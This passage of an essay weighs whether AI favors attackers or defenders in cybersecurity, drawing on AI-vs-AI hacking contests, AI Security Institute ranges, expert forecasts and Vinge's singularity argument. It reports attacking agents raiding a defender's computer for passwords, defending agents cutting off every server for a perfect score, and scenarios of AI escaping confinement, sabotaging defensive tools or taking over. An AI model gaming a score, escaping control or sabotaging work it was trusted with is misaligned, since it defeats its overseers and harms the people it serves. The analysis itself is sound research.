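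But patching one flaw is an easy standard to meet, and it doesn't keep out an attacker who uses a different flaw or is already inside. Attackers got into eight of the 25 patched machines (32%) and five of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). This doesn't show that the patches did harm, because the machines that were easiest to patch may also have been the easiest to attack. Two copies of one model probably find the same obvious flaws.

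A patch can also break the machine. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost some uptime, and defending agents often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login. One agent fixed a flaw without losing any uptime. It found a service running a reporting program in a debugging mode that attackers could exploit, saved a copy of the script, switched the mode off and restarted the service.

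When Balassone and colleagues counted only patches with full uptime, the defenders' success rate fell from 54% to 24%. When they also required that no attacker got in, it fell to 15%. The defenders' lead disappears under both criteria, since neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28%.

Other reasonable definitions give different results. In the table below, the counts of 33 and 18 are totals of the individual match results, and the other figures are from the study.

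| What counts as a successful defense | Machines (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker got in | 33 | 72% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Services stayed up and no attacker got in | 18 | 39% |
| The defender patched a flaw and services stayed up | 11 | 24% |
| The defender patched a flaw, services stayed up and no attacker got in | 7 | 15% |

The distributor of laboratory supplies would probably choose the 39% figure. If its services are running and nobody has broken in, it has little reason to care whether an agent patched something that day. By that standard, defenders did better than attackers again. But the defending agents on 11 of those 18 machines had patched nothing, and an attacker with more than 15 minutes might have got in.

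Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter definitions as near-parity, but 46 machines are too few to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defender lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30. The results also aren't fully independent, because in 16 of the 23 matches the teams either both patched a flaw or both failed to. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model dates from May 2025. Alias Robotics, which developed the agents' software, took part in the study, and Balassone and colleagues recommend that software to defenders.

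### Live contests on whole networks

Some of the same researchers then moved from single machines to practice networks called cyber ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and, in their main runs, also as the defender. The defender knew the network's layout and had administrator passwords. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags.

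| Network | Defender | Flags the attacker took |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One agent on one web server | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 30 |

An agent that guarded one machine achieved little, because the attacker used an identical machine next to it. A single agent that controlled every machine stopped the attacker completely, and on the larger network it cost $1.31 in model fees. Putting a separate agent on each of the 30 machines also stopped the attacker, but cost $63.

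The defending agents achieved these zeros on the 30-machine network by setting the firewalls to refuse connections by default, which, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, made every server unreachable. The scoring counted flags and ignored uptime, so the outage earned a perfect defensive score, although it would have counted as a failure under the uptime rule of the 2025 matches.

The researchers also used two larger and more realistic networks and counted the machines the attacker took over. In about four hours on a simulated company network, an unopposed attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it found. Against a defender, it took over six in about 12 hours. The defender had changed all the passwords in the company's main account system and blocked an attempt to guess logins, but it had left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, searched the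 logs and found the defender's commands, which included an administrator's new password.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the defender tripled the time the attacker needed, but the delay depends on what the attacker wants. They report that it copied the password data for every account at about hour 4.5, so an attacker that only wanted credentials could have stopped long before hour 12.

The defender won on the other network, which simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes, blocked it 16 minutes later, and lost no machines in almost seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had taken 16 machines over several sessions totaling about 48 hours. Single undefended sessions are a fairer comparison for a seven-hour run: the attacker took three machines in one of about four hours and eight in another of about 11 hours.

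A weaker model, alias2-mini, also lost no machines when it defended this network, although it put firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place before the contest, stopped the attacker. On the company network, where the defender had to make more decisions, alias2-mini locked itself out after four hours and the attacker took 11 machines.

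The two sides used equal models but didn't have equal resources. On the larger networks, the defender started 30 minutes early. The researchers also forbade the attacker to touch the defender's computer, a rule real intruders wouldn't obey. They added it because blocked attackers had started to go after that computer. In one early run, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer the two shared and found administrator passwords in them. The attackers were also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think they probably overestimated how well defenders detect intruders.

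One way to prevent self-inflicted outages is to restrict what a defending agent can do. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let agents request only actions from a fixed list, and the software rejected any request in the wrong format. In 18 trials on a small company network, the agents contained an attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware 13 times. They failed to act in the other five, four times because the software rejected the agent's output and once because the agent chose to do nothing. A fixed list makes reckless actions less likely, but the network still needs a backup defense for when the agent fails to act.

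### What models do when nobody defends

There is much more evidence about attack alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

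In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between three and six. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

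AISI also measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete, in terms of how long they would take a human expert. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

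The doubling times are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and the newest models complete nearly all of those, so the tests can no longer measure how much more the models could do. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

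None of these tests included an active defender. AISI calls its two ranges "undefended" and gives the attacker its first foothold. The agent therefore faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. If each step carried the independent 5% chance of detection assumed earlier, an intruder would get through all 32 steps unseen about 19% of the time. If every alarm stopped the attack, a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. A real agent might move more quietly if it knew somebody was watching, but this can't be tested on The Last Ones.

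AISI's next major result came from Zero Energy, a better protected network that simulates a company doing sensitive research. Its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

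The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had to obtain an administrator's scrambled password from the research part of the network. They formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services and built their own tools.

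Zero Energy gives some evidence that automatic protection software, which ran on its machines, doesn't stop the strongest models. But no human or AI responded to the intrusion, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' credential protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse such work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

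OpenAI agents under test also broke into a real network, Hugging Face's, in July 2026. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the break-in as a complete autonomous attack.

### Why defense is harder to test

Defenders are harder to test than attackers. To test an attacker, researchers need only a target network and something to steal, such as a password. If the attacker steals it, the attack worked, and researchers can reset the network and run the same test on the next model. Testing a defender also requires an attacker, and a poor attacker makes any defender look good. In the 2025 matches, 16 of the 33 machines that nobody entered had received no patch, so patching can't explain why those 16 weren't entered.

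Defense also has no natural end point, because a defender has to keep the network safe and usable for as long as the company exists. An attack ends when the attacker reaches the goal, so AISI can measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided the problem of open-ended defense by testing repairs without a live intruder. In May, AISI said it was adding active defenses to its ranges, but Zero Energy still had no security team in December.

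A fair contest would first need comparable budgets, which are harder to set than equal amounts of computing because an attack may last 15 hours, while a defender has to be ready all year. If the $1.31 defender cost that much every hour, it would cost about $11,500 a year, enough for 68 attacks at $168 each. To measure the offense-defense balance, researchers would have to fix the attacker's budget and increase the defender's until attacks rarely succeeded. The published contests compare a few defenses but don't search for the cheapest one that works.

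Such a search takes many runs. A single contest without a break-in can't rule out an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time. If 59 independent attacks all fail, researchers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%. At $168 each, those attacks would cost about $10,000. If the attacker can try 20 times a year and the company wants a yearly risk below 5%, researchers would need about 1,170 attacks, all of them failures, which would cost nearly $200,000. A large laboratory or a government could afford that, though running the defender would cost extra.

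The defender should also have a head start, because a company normally knows its own network before an attacker does. But 30 minutes is arbitrary. It is too short to represent a company that has spent years on its security, and too long for one whose attacker already has a stolen password or knows of a flaw the company hasn't found. Researchers could run the same contest with no head start, with a day and with a month, and report how much the extra time helps the defender.

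Finally, a fair test needs users on the network. If there are none, a defender can block every connection without disrupting anyone's work, as the agents on the 30-machine network did. Users would log in from home, send large files and forget their passwords, and the test would count how much of their work the defender prevented. They would also give the attacker people to deceive. On the network with the two organizations, an attacking agent sent 21 phishing emails, but nobody was there to open them.

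The results of even a fair contest would apply only to the models that took part. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect gains in attack to come with equivalent gains in defense, since both agents use the same model. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because they show that a model can be much better at one job than the other. On the small networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but was as effective at stopping Opus 4.6 as Opus 4.6 itself was. Researchers could test the expectation by pitting each new model against itself on the same network, with the same users and budgets, and recording whether the defender succeeds more or less often from one model to the next.

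## The forecast that attackers gain first and defenders later

Published contests can't yet show which side gains as models improve, but the most common forecast is that attackers will gain first and defenders later.

### Who expects this

Bruce Schneier made an early version of this forecast in 2018, but he predicted only that AI could shift the balance toward defenders, not that attackers would benefit first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, an essay on his website, Schneier on Security, he observes that computers are fast and work at any scale, while people can tell a real attack from a false alarm and decide how to respond. He thinks defense lags behind offense because of the work that people do in it, so it has more to gain when machines take over human work. He expects both sides to improve, but believes AI can "tip the scales more toward defense".

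Guo and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, partly because most tools for defenders also help attackers. An AI that can write and test a patch can help write an exploit, and one that installs patches across a company could install malware the same way. Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. Guo and colleagues think the balance may gradually shift toward defenders once they get early access to new models, let AI write and check patches, and build more software with formal verification. Tougher law enforcement might also help by making a failed attack worse for the attacker.

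The National Academies also think attackers will probably gain in the near term, because AI shortens the stages of an attack and reduces the skill required. They think the advantage could later shift toward defenders, provided that investment and coordination continue. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Better practices followed only after major security incidents, so if the comparison holds, defenders may not improve until they have suffered serious damage.

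Schneier's later essays emphasize different halves of the forecast. In October 2025, he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that AI agents threatened to tip the balance completely toward attackers. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, May 2026) predicts a more dangerous short term, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, followed by an endgame that favors defenders. A September post (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the record number of patches as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. But a patch count measures what software makers release, and the same post warns that attackers will turn these patches into exploits as soon as they come out.

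Simmons, in *AI & Security*, quotes Anthropic's view that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies are careless about how they release their models.

The International AI Safety Report leaves open which side will benefit more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, almost reverses the usual forecast. It holds that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, and describes three developments that could change this. One is the rising cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough search of one system for vulnerabilities costs $200. A company with 500 systems would pay $100,000 to search them all, while an attacker could pick five and pay $1,000. Most older automated tools cost so little to run that this difference hardly mattered.

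The other two developments are fully automated attacks and unreliable AI. Cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated ones take months to plan, and AI could remove that delay. Unreliable AI favors whichever side cares less about collateral damage, which is usually the attacker. CNAS still considers the outcome "not predetermined" and thinks decisions about research and deployment can influence it.

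### Five premises

The usual forecast depends on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. Criminals have adopted it quickly, but so have some well-funded software makers, such as Mozilla.
2. Defenders can search their own systems first. A company that keeps its code private can do this, but attackers can search open-source software as soon as it is public.
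3. The supply of flaws can run out. Firefox's record leaves this open, because stronger models have kept finding flaws that earlier ones missed.
4. Owners install the fixes. Many install them late, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems.
5. No other way in matters as much as software flaws. This is false today, because stolen logins and deception begin about as many breaches as flaws do.

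Faster adoption by attackers supports the forecast that they will gain first. The argument that defenders will gain later depends on all four of the other premises. If each has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The chance that defenders gain later could be higher, since they might also win by other means, such as proofs that prevent flaws.

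The premises can also hold for one organization and fail for another, so defenders may not all gain the advantage at the same time. A phone maker that searches its own code and sends updates directly to every phone might gain it years before a hospital does.

According to an article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and security, software flaws caused most of the security problems that specialists and officials dealt with in the internet's early decades, and deception mattered less than it does now. If defenders remove most flaws, attackers will presumably rely even more on stolen logins and deception.

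### If AI becomes much stronger

People who look further ahead, to AI that is far better at hacking than any person, disagree about whether attackers or defenders would win. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how large a lead one side would have.

A 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, predicted that language models would probably be superhuman at hacking by 2030 and would pose a serious threat. Some readers replied that defenders can eventually make their software unhackable, while attackers have no equivalent end state. Their argument assumes that AI improves gradually, so that an attacker with a new model faces software the previous model has already checked. But Firefox's record suggests that even a one-generation lead can let an attacker break in.

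Other readers accepted that software could become free of bugs but expected problems before then. Companies took years to remove MD5, an insecure method of checking data, from important programs. Hardware may take even longer to fix, and patches cannot remove the weaknesses of the people who use these systems.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also expects defenders to win in the end. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, one version of which ends with AI systems killing nearly everyone. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reprints Buterin's essay and replies to it.

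Buterin accepts that if only attackers have a superhuman bug finder, they will find many bugs. But he argues that once everyone has one, developers can run it before each release and remove the bugs first. He also cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, although his trendline comes from a survey that an AI tool compiled. He expects some flaws to remain because people's intentions are complicated, and others to remain in parts of the software that don't matter for security. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over a system that keeps people alive. But flaws that come from complicated intentions can be serious, like the rule that gave a dismissed employee access to the distributor's payroll.

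Buterin wants most defense to "armor the sheep", making everything harder to attack, instead of hunting down attackers. In May 2026 he argued that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important security tools (Inabinet, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*). He doesn't expect hardening to work if one side is far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap that lets whoever makes it find every further improvement first and take over everything.

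Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better when feasible, but thinks it sometimes isn't. Societies, for example, deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't work. He expects the leading AI projects to merge or push out their rivals, so there may be no comparable AI on the defending side. He fears that trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but thinks that making an AI trustworthy could itself delay a company by more than three months. Secure networks might not be enough either, because even if France's networks resisted every attack, France would still have to defeat the leading AI's army of robots.

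Tom Davidson, one of the commenters, thinks a six-month delay is tolerable because both a takeover and the infrastructure to resist it would take years. Abram Demski objects that defenders would get their tools from the same few AI systems. If those systems wanted to take over, they could make the tools badly or not at all. Davidson answers that people could compare an AI's proposals with those of human experts and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one.

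The importance of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. If the length doubled every month, it could complete tasks 64 times as long. Kokotajlo has very fast progress in mind, so he can reasonably worry about a lead that would look modest at the 2026 rate.

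Another argument for the attacker's advantage doesn't assume that the attacker has a lead. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) considers attacking and defending systems that are both powerful enough to take over the world. Its "single domain theorem" is that an attacker who wins in one field, such as hacking or biology, defeats the whole defense if that field is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, and the difficult question is whether any single field is enough. Most network intrusions aren't enough for a takeover, though the theft of an AI laboratory's most capable model comes closer.

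otto.barten and Martin also argue that defenders have to obey the law. A private company's defensive AI would have few legal options outside its clients' own servers. A police AI would have to wait until somebody broke the law, and could act only in its own country. The attacking AI could meanwhile copy itself to any server it managed to break into. This would put the defender at a disadvantage even if the two systems were equally capable. On the other hand, a lawful defender may have more money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. They conclude that the balance is uncertain.

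### When "later" is

Few of these forecasts give a date.

| Forecast | Who gains first | When defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier, 2018 | Not discussed | No date |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Attackers | No date |
| CNAS, 2025 | Defenders, so far | Left open |
| National Academies, 2026 | Attackers | No date, and only with sustained investment and coordination |
| Schneier, May 2026 | Attackers | No date |

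In a September 2026 post quoted by Crowdfund Insider, Buterin wrote that he was optimistic about security in the long term and saw the transition as the main problem. He gave no date either. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects AI's discovery of zero-days to favor defense eventually, after a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027 while owners are slow to install patches. His reasoning resembles Anderson's arithmetic, in which much more searching by both sides eventually favors the defender. But he thinks AI's ability to exploit flaws, as opposed to finding them, mostly favors attackers.

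A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong. Its supporters can say that the short term isn't over yet if break-ins increase in 2028, or that the long term has begun if they fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers pull ahead whenever AI improves rapidly, because installing fixes takes longer than launching attacks. Each new generation of models could then restart the short term, and defenders might not gain the advantage until progress slows.

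The forecast is also hard to use without a date. A hospital that expects two dangerous years might disconnect some of its machines and wait, but if it expects twenty, it should probably replace them. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, told executives to act within months, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. From that advice, a hospital can work out when to start but not how long the danger will last.

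A testable version of the forecast would name a measure, a group of organizations and a year. For example, it could predict that ransomware will stop work at a smaller share of American hospitals in 2030 than in 2025. Schneier's September post at least names a measure, the number of vulnerabilities found. He predicts that this number will keep rising as AI gets better at finding them and then fall as they run out, but says that the height of the peak and the timing are unknown. Even a fall would be ambiguous, because the number also drops when people search less.

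The prediction of superhuman hacking by 2030 is easier to check because it has a date. It looked on track by December 2026, when two OpenAI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest network. But it is a prediction about ability, which attackers and defenders can both use.

In his 2018 essay, Schneier imagined AI that discovers new flaws, and more importantly new types of flaw, and then exploits or patches them automatically. By late 2026, AI had found huge numbers of flaws and written working exploits, though Mozilla had seen no new types of flaw. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* calls Mythos an incremental step, but notes that models from five years earlier could not have found the same flaws. In 2018 Schneier also imagined AI that adapts to an opponent. Attacking agents have done this fairly well, but defending agents have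 sometimes locked themselves out of their own machines.

Schneier's main claim, that defense would gain more, has not clearly come true. He expected AI to help defenders by doing work that people had done, but attackers had also depended on scarce skilled people, and AI already does much of their work. Defenders still need people to decide whether to trust a patch and when to install it. Schneier warned that many of his details were probably wrong, and that AI would probably create new asymmetries nobody could foresee.

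On the day the essay appeared on the website, a reader named David Rudling commented that attackers would gain the advantage unless software makers paid for AI security testing as part of development. Mozilla now does this kind of testing on Firefox, but a volunteer who maintains a small library can't match its resources.

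## Vinge's predictability horizon and minds smarter than the forecaster

Schneier warned in 2018 that AI would create asymmetries between attackers and defenders that nobody could foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already argued more broadly that people can't extrapolate past the point where minds greater than their own begin to act. If he was right, forecasting a contest between two very advanced AI systems may be impossible.

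### What Vinge wrote

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer amplifies. When he tried something like a sequel about an amplified human, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him nobody could write that story. In a later note on the episode, reprinted on the Arbital page *Vinge's Law*, he described the arrival of greater intelligences as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could.

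In January 1983 Vinge published the idea in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the page and dates the modern use of the term to it. Vinge compared the coming change to the center of a black hole.

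The best-known version of the predictability horizon is in a conference paper, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, after which people would have to discard their old models of the world. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

The same paper contains a forecast about security. In response to the hope that a superhuman machine could be safely confined, Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in their homes, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom, though he didn't say what the advice would be.

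Vinge stated his claim more strongly at some times than at others. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded by Elon University, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998, replying to critics, he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. His intuition still favored the stronger claim, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it and said a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible.

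The word "horizon" comes from Vinge's readers and doesn't appear in the 1993 paper. One of the 1998 critics cited a list of meanings of "singularity" that included "prediction horizon", and Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had meant. That September, in a mailing-list discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he said he still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested to him the kind of technological change that people had always adapted to. He expected something closer to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky later called Vinge's view the "Event Horizon" school, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

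### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky's essay explains the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play chess at least as well as it does. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict anything about a future shaped by minds smarter than humans.

The conclusion goes too far. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Users of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, call this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which a forecaster facing a smarter agent becomes less sure of its actions but more sure of the outcome.

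LessWrong's page illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a weak player with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same odds. The weak player would make the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If half the legal moves at every turn were fatal blunders, RandomBlue would avoid blundering for 40 turns in only about one in a trillion games.

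When Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it has probably found something the weak player missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The 5% figures don't reflect that Deep Blue chooses all its moves for the same purpose.

The same thing happens in network security. Suppose the distributor of laboratory supplies has twelve possible entry points, only one of which is open, and nobody at the company knows which. The company gives each entry point a one in twelve chance of being the one an intruder tries, whether the intruder is a novice or an expert. But a novice who tries one at random gets in one time in twelve, while an expert who can tell which one is open always gets in.

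A forecaster can be confident in the outcome only if they know that one side is much stronger. Kasparov, for example, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. The goal must also be possible. In chess, even a very intelligent player can't checkmate anybody with only a king left.

### Applying the argument to attackers and defenders

Vingean uncertainty leads to different conclusions depending on which side has AI.

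If AI attackers face human defenders with conventional tools, we should expect the attackers to reach any achievable goal by a route we can't predict. Two OpenAI models found such a route through the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network. The institute hadn't expected this because it had underestimated the models.

AI defenders should usually beat human attackers, but this prediction is weaker because the attackers can avoid the AI, for example by phoning the help desk or bribing the accountant. Even a brilliant defender can protect only the parts of the company that it can watch and change.

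The prediction fails when the attacker and defender are equally capable. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a very capable attacker will get in and 95% sure that a very capable defender will keep every attacker out. When the two meet, these estimates can't both be right, because they add up to 190% and the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 100%. The forecaster can't tell which estimate to lower from how intelligent the systems are.

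Chess ratings show how this works. The usual formula predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings, d. Adding a term s for the advantage of playing one side of the board gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

In chess, White moves first and scores about 55% between equal players, an advantage worth about 35 rating points. Color is the only source of advantage in that case, but it hardly matters when one player is 800 points stronger, since that player should score 99.2% with White and 98.8% with Black. Nobody knows how large the corresponding advantage is in network security, or whether it favors the attacker or the defender. If it were worth 800 points to the defender, an attacker would have to be 800 points stronger just to have an even chance.

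Vinge's argument is also about what the forecaster can foresee, which may be much less than what the opponents can. Two matched systems might predict each other fairly well even when no person can predict either. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that anyone could in theory predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That would take far too long by hand, but a defender with a copy of the attacker's model can run it on their own network to see where it gets in.

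Mozilla's search of Firefox is close to this. The prediction won't be exact, because language models' outputs are partly random and attackers write their own instructions. The prediction also helps little against an attacker whose model is better than any the defender can get.

### Games with a known result

If the two sides' skill cancels out, the result depends on the structure of the contest, meaning what each side may do, what it can see and what counts as winning. For some games, mathematicians have worked out exactly how structure affects the result.

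In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Computers had worked on the problem, with interruptions, for 18 years. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. James Allen and Victor Allis showed independently in 1988 that the first player can always win by starting in the middle column. With perfect play, starting one column to the side leads to a draw, and starting further out lets the second player win.

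Both games look fair, since the players have equal pieces and take turns. Measuring the players' memory, speed and experience would not show which game favors the first player. Watching strong players would help more. When the checkers champion Marion Tinsley played the program Chinook in 1992, 33 of their 39 games were draws. For the same reason, contests between matched AI systems are better evidence about the offense-defense balance than tests of each system's capabilities.

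However, contests between weak players can be a poor guide to contests between strong ones. Two small children playing Connect Four make so many mistakes that each wins a fair share of the games, but a perfect first player wins every time. As both players improve, the results move toward the outcome that the rules favor. The near-even matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about matched systems several generations later. The balance could move a long way in either direction even if both sides remain equally skilled.

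A very small network game can be solved in the same way. Suppose all twelve of the distributor's entry points are open, but the defender can watch nine of them and stop anyone who tries those. The attacker gets one attempt, and neither side knows the other's choice. An attacker who picks at random has a 3 in 12 chance of getting in, or 25%, whichever nine the defender watches. The defender can hold any attacker to that same 25% by picking the nine at random, so neither side can improve on it by being smarter.

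Other changes matter a great deal. The attacker never gets in if the defender adds three more watchers, and always gets in if it can find out which entry points are unwatched. Assigning prices to watchers and attempts would give an exact offense-defense balance for perfect players of this game.

Real networks are much harder to solve because nobody has a complete list of the moves, every software update changes the rules, and the contest never ends.

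### Whether a network is a rich domain

The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls domains that resist this kind of analysis "rich". A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search for all the best strategies, and if what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily rule out that someone could reach a given goal. The opposite is a closed domain such as tic-tac-toe on paper, where anyone can learn perfect play and a superhuman player can't do better.

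According to the Alignment Forum, tic-tac-toe played in the real world is a richer domain than the abstract game of Go. Go is vastly more complicated, but real tic-tac-toe players can step outside the rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real chess game that appear in no chess book, such as bribing the referee, switching pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

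A process can cause surprises of this kind without being smarter than the forecaster. In an example from the Alignment Forum, an evolutionary algorithm (a program that makes random changes and keeps the ones that work) produced a clock circuit by wiring transistors into a radio.

The Internet is near the rich end of the Alignment Forum's list, just before the real world as a whole, but some parts of a network are much less rich than others. The function that guards the distributor's payroll is closed in this sense, and so is the verified part of the seL4 kernel, as long as the proofs' assumptions hold. The people who use the network are at the rich extreme, because nobody can list everything that might persuade an accountant.

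Hardware limits are harder to judge. Before Rowhammer, a careful engineer might have said that a program can't change memory it never writes to. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) quotes two arguments that apply here. One is that we know chemistry well enough to be sure that no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The other is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain.

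The argument about the tenth century seems more relevant to hardware so far, because researchers keep finding effects that the simple model of memory leaves out. It applies less to a proof about a program, because a discovery in physics can undermine such a proof only if it contradicts one of the proof's assumptions.

Whether a domain is rich also depends on the goal. If the distributor's invoice agent can pay only a fixed list of accounts, the domain is closed for attackers who want money sent to a new account but still rich for those who only want to disrupt the company's payments. Similarly, no message sent over the network can alter a backup disk in a locked drawer, although a message might persuade an employee to fetch the disk.

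Defenders can therefore close off some goals without foreseeing any of the attacks. Attackers will then pursue whatever goals remain. How much this helps depends on whether the goals defenders can close off include the most important ones.

Vinge's argument also applies to the defender's own AI. According to Arbital, anyone who approves the design of an agent smarter than themselves must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. A company that gives an agent control of its firewalls is in that position, as were the researchers whose defending agents made every server unreachable. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of actions makes it more predictable, but also prevents it from using any good idea that isn't on the list.

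### Hex and the one-time pad

People can sometimes know the outcome despite complexity. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. A draw is impossible, because exactly one player has connected their sides whenever the board is full.

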